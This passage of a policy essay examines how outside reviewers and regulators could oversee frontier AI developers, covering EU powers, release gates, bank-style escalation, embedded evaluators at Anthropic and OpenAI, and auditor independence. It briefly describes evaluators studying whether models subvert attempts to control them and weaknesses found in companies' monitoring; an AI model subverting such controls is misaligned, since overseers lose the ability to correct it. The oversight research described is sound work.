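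The Act also provides a way to settle disputes over whether an evaluation has been triggered. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert that a model may pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can then open an evaluation even if the developer disagrees. After the evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding.

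These powers are only four months old, and nobody can tell yet how readily the Commission will use them. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. Disputes over access are also likely, because the Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Withdrawing a model from sale also doesn't stop the company's own staff from using it.

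### No review, no release

A release gate bars a developer from releasing a model until the review is finished, which gives the developer a strong reason to hand over the evidence quickly. Without a gate, the developer can earn money from the model while the regulator has to press for an overdue review.

Amodei called for a gate of this kind in June 2026. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw any model whose risk was unacceptable. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before airlines may fly them. But AI evaluators mostly lack the agreed technical standards that aircraft inspectors check against.

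A gate can also apply after a compliance review finds a fault. Homewood and colleagues compare three rules for what a company does next.

| Rule | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay nothing | Least disruption, which may make a first review easier to accept | Little reason to fix the fault, and little assurance for outsiders |
| Delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas | Pressure to fix what matters most | Hasty or inadequate repairs; staff may resent the reviews |
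| Delay certain actions until the company complies everywhere | The strongest pressure and the most assurance | The highest cost, the least flexibility, and still a temptation to make quick repairs |

The actions could be a public release, internal use, a training run or switching on a new ability. Suppose the December review of Heron, the hypothetical model, finds that staff began using it without the promised April test and that three training records are missing. If testing before internal use is a key area and training records are not, the second rule holds back Heron's successor until the company can show that it tests models before staff use them. The third rule also holds the successor back until someone has found or rebuilt the records, a requirement that would probably do little for safety.

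Even the most demanding package in the paper uses the second rule, and that seems right. But the paper covers voluntary reviews, and it lets the company decide which findings it agrees with before delaying anything. A gate imposed from outside can't leave that decision to the company, so the regulator would need to set the key areas in advance and let the reviewer make the finding, with a quick appeal to someone else.

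Outside reviews also have to be fast enough for the gate. METR's two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report. A wait of 83 days would be too long for a developer that finishes a new model every 70 days, as in the earlier example.

A practical gate would require a short list of specific checks, with a deadline for the reviewer as well as the developer, and leave the full review for later. The first gate should come before staff use a model with tools, since a gate at public release would have missed the research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. The regulator also has to decide what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. If the model goes ahead automatically, a developer gains by slowing the reviewer down, but if it has to wait, an understaffed reviewer can hold up the whole company.

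A developer that sets its own conditions for proceeding, as OpenAI does with its safety cases, avoids these delays, but outsiders have to trust its claim that it has met them. In August, for example, OpenAI kept a significant amount of Astra and cyber research on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### How bank supervisors escalate

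Bank supervisors follow a series of steps that seldom begins with a fine, and a bank that ignores one step knows what the next will be.

| At a bank | A possible equivalent for a late risk report |
|---|---|
| Examiners write up a "matter requiring attention", and the bank has to say how and when it will fix it | Written notice that the report is overdue |
| The board signs an informal agreement with the supervisor | The board commits to a date |
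| The supervisor issues a formal order, usually public and enforceable in court | A binding date and a list of tests the report must include |
| The supervisor fines the bank for each day of a violation, over $2 million a day in the worst cases | A daily fine |
| The supervisor limits growth, dividends or new business | No new models or tools in internal use |
| The supervisor bans executives from banking, or the authorities close the bank | Withdrawal of the model |

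The limit on growth may be the most useful of these for AI. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It lifted the cap in 2025, after the bank had repaired its controls and outside reviewers had checked the work. The restriction was expensive for shareholders, but the public could tolerate it because the bank could keep serving its customers. Similarly, a freeze on new models would let customers keep the models they had while the developer steadily lost ground to its competitors.

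This process can take seven years, but a frontier developer's supervisor would have much less time. The six-model example from the comparison with banks suggests 74 days between the missed date and the freeze, because the first analysis of a model had to be ready within 184 days and quarterly reports took up to 110. That is enough for a notice, an order and a few weeks of fines. If capability doubles every 89 days instead of 122, only 8 days are left. That is too few for a series of steps, so the freeze would have to start automatically when the report is late.

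### What the embedded evaluators can do so far

A reviewer who comes only on a fixed date also arrives knowing nothing about the months before, a weakness that standing access addresses. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders access, on very different terms.

| Evaluator and company | Duration and task | Access | Publication |
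|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Limited to the review | Anthropic has to approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; whether models subvert attempts to control them | Agreed code, data, training results and model versions; staff chosen by OpenAI | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence shown |
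| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site; the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers | Will share its findings with the public |

The Anthropic terms, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, came out of hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Under the final terms, METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged documents and some details of model architecture remain off limits. The limit on architecture details could matter for a schedule. A better architecture raises effective compute without more hardware, so a reviewer who can't see it will find it harder to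 tell whether a compute trigger has been reached.

At OpenAI, the limits are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" covering training, evaluations and internal deployment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it looks bad. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what it could and could not examine. Every evaluator's contract should include this right, because it gives readers a fair chance of spotting a gap.

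Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the six-week pilot an "initial exercise". A visit with an end date doesn't really count as standing access by the definition used here, and OpenAI can decide whether there will be another.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approving the individual researchers. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but much of the criticism rests on the published terms. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and has announced "deep access" but has said little about what that includes.

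In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains mainly about assessors' access to staff. She thinks only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

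The restriction on conversations is hard to defend, because a reviewer most needs to meet employees who have doubts about a skipped test. The case for letting reviewers read Slack is weaker. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. After an incident, a reviewer could instead ask for the messages around it.

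None of the terms described here lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. METR's influence at Anthropic depends on what it publishes and on how customers, employees and legislators react. Resident bank examiners can start the process that leads to an order, but their reports and ratings are confidential, and the bank may not publish them either. Ideally, an outside body for AI could both publish its findings and start such a process. Until one exists, an evaluator with the right to publish is more useful to the public than one placed inside the company without that right.

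Six people may also be too few to use the access they have. Krell, the security consultant quoted earlier, says in Global Security Mag that employee-level access brings "employee-level volume". Risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results all arrive at once, while the team is also designing its own evaluations. He suggests watching whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. That would be easy to check, and a regulator could require a minimum number of reviewers for each model in internal use.

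### Choosing and paying the reviewer

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can get a favorable report without bribing anyone, by picking the firm that found the fewest problems last time.

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, shows how such a conflict can arise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it would risk a much larger business relationship by publishing findings that damage Anthropic.

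Nonprofits avoid this by using donors' money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is probably shorter on staff than on money. But donors can change their priorities, and a yearly legal duty can't depend on their goodwill.

It is acceptable for developers to pay for their evaluations if they can't withhold the payment. National banks fund their supervisor, the OCC, through compulsory fees, and a bank that disliked its last examination can't pay less. The pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed would work much the same way. A regulator could also collect the fee and assign each developer a reviewer from an approved list.

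Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with parts of this problem. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over harm. That would give developers a strong reason to seek reviews, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would need to withdraw approval from organisations that certified bad work. AB 1405 proposed a public register on which AI auditors would have to enrol before carrying out audits required by state law, and a way for people to report misconduct. A register would help developers find qualified auditors and let the public see complaints, but developers would still choose who audits them.

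Rotation is the usual remedy for reviewers who grow too close to a client. US law requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand over after five years, and the EU generally requires companies such as banks and listed firms to change audit firms after ten. So few teams are qualified to evaluate frontier AI that changing the organisation could mean replacing the only one that understands a developer's systems. Changing the lead reviewer every two or three years would be easier. Barring reviewers from taking a job with the developer for a year afterwards would also help, because reviewers and safety staff come from the same small pool.

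### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory that broke its promise to the president by never hiring an auditor would not be breaking the law.

The clearest public steps since then have come from the two companies with embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. In November, OpenAI presented its four assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, made before the accord. A weak common standard can do harm if it gives a company an easier commitment to cite than its own.

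These projects also probably don't amount to an audit. Apollo Research will study whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests. This work is valuable, but it won't show whether OpenAI ran each evaluation when it said it would. An auditor under the accord could start with a list of promised dates and the records for each evaluation.

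Signing could still have legal consequences. California's unfair competition law covers misleading statements, and the state's suit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company said about its safeguards. A company that advertised an external audit it didn't have would take a similar risk. The developers could make the accord much stronger without any new law by naming their auditor, the period the audit covers and the date the results will come out.

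### Secrecy and the security of model weights

Companies object that reviewers often need the same evidence that competitors would most like to have. One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Narrow redactions don't remove this conflict, as the heavy redaction of METR's November study showed.

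A public authority can solve this problem more easily than a nonprofit can, because it can read the full text under a duty of confidentiality and publish only its conclusion, as bank examiners do with customers' loans. The public then has to trust the authority, but someone outside the company has seen the evidence and can act on it. Anthropic's tiers partly follow this approach, since reviewers at the second level see more than those at the first and can publish without permission.

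Every outsider with access is also another target for thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. That is about a dozen a year, but the rate can't be calculated without knowing how many outsiders had access. METR reported two notable incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

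The replies are mostly practical. METR (2026) says it monitors its systems for unusual access, reviews who has permission to see what, and commissions security tests at least once a year. Its automated workflows escalate alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, which seems long for an organisation that holds frontier developers' secrets. Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers like employees, logging every file they open, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

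Few reviews require a copy of the weights. Apollo Research will be able to query unfinished versions of OpenAI's models, and METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's hardware, so neither arrangement requires a model to leave the company. Reviewers can also find weaknesses that the company missed, as METR did in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring. A developer worried about theft should probably limit what reviewers can take away before limiting what they can see.

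### Box-ticking

Another objection is that a compulsory review turns into paperwork. A company can make a vague promise checkable by translating it into controls that a reviewer marks as present or absent. In a hypothetical example from Homewood and colleagues, a company promises to keep a safety case accurate after release, and the controls include two named monitors and a quarterly review of the threats. The company could pass the quarterly check by holding the meeting, even if it learned nothing from it.

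The paper acknowledges that rigid controls could also slow a company's response to new risks. But without them, reviewers have to decide what "accurate" means and might disagree about the same evidence. A sensible compromise is to use simple controls for dates and records and leave the quality of the tests to specialists. The reviewer can read the minutes to check that the quarterly meeting took place, then pick one threat from them and ask what changed as a result. If nothing has changed after four meetings, the control needs replacing.

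A regulator can make the same mistake by counting how many reports arrive on time. It would learn more by sampling a few reports and repeating some of their tests.

### Moving elsewhere

Companies sometimes warn that strict rules will drive them to another state or country. The threat carries some weight in California, though the state still sued OpenAI. AI-related venture capital there came to $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

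A developer that carried out a threat to move its head office would still be subject to the rules in Europe and New York unless it also gave up its customers there. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and New York's law covers models that companies deploy or operate in the state.

The objection is stronger for models that only staff use, because a company can train and run them almost anywhere without placing them on a market. If a state froze internal deployment, the work might move to a data center abroad. The state could respond by making review of internal models a condition of selling the public ones. For example, a developer that wanted to sell Heron in Illinois would have to show the reviewer the records for every model it used to build Heron, including those it ran in another country.
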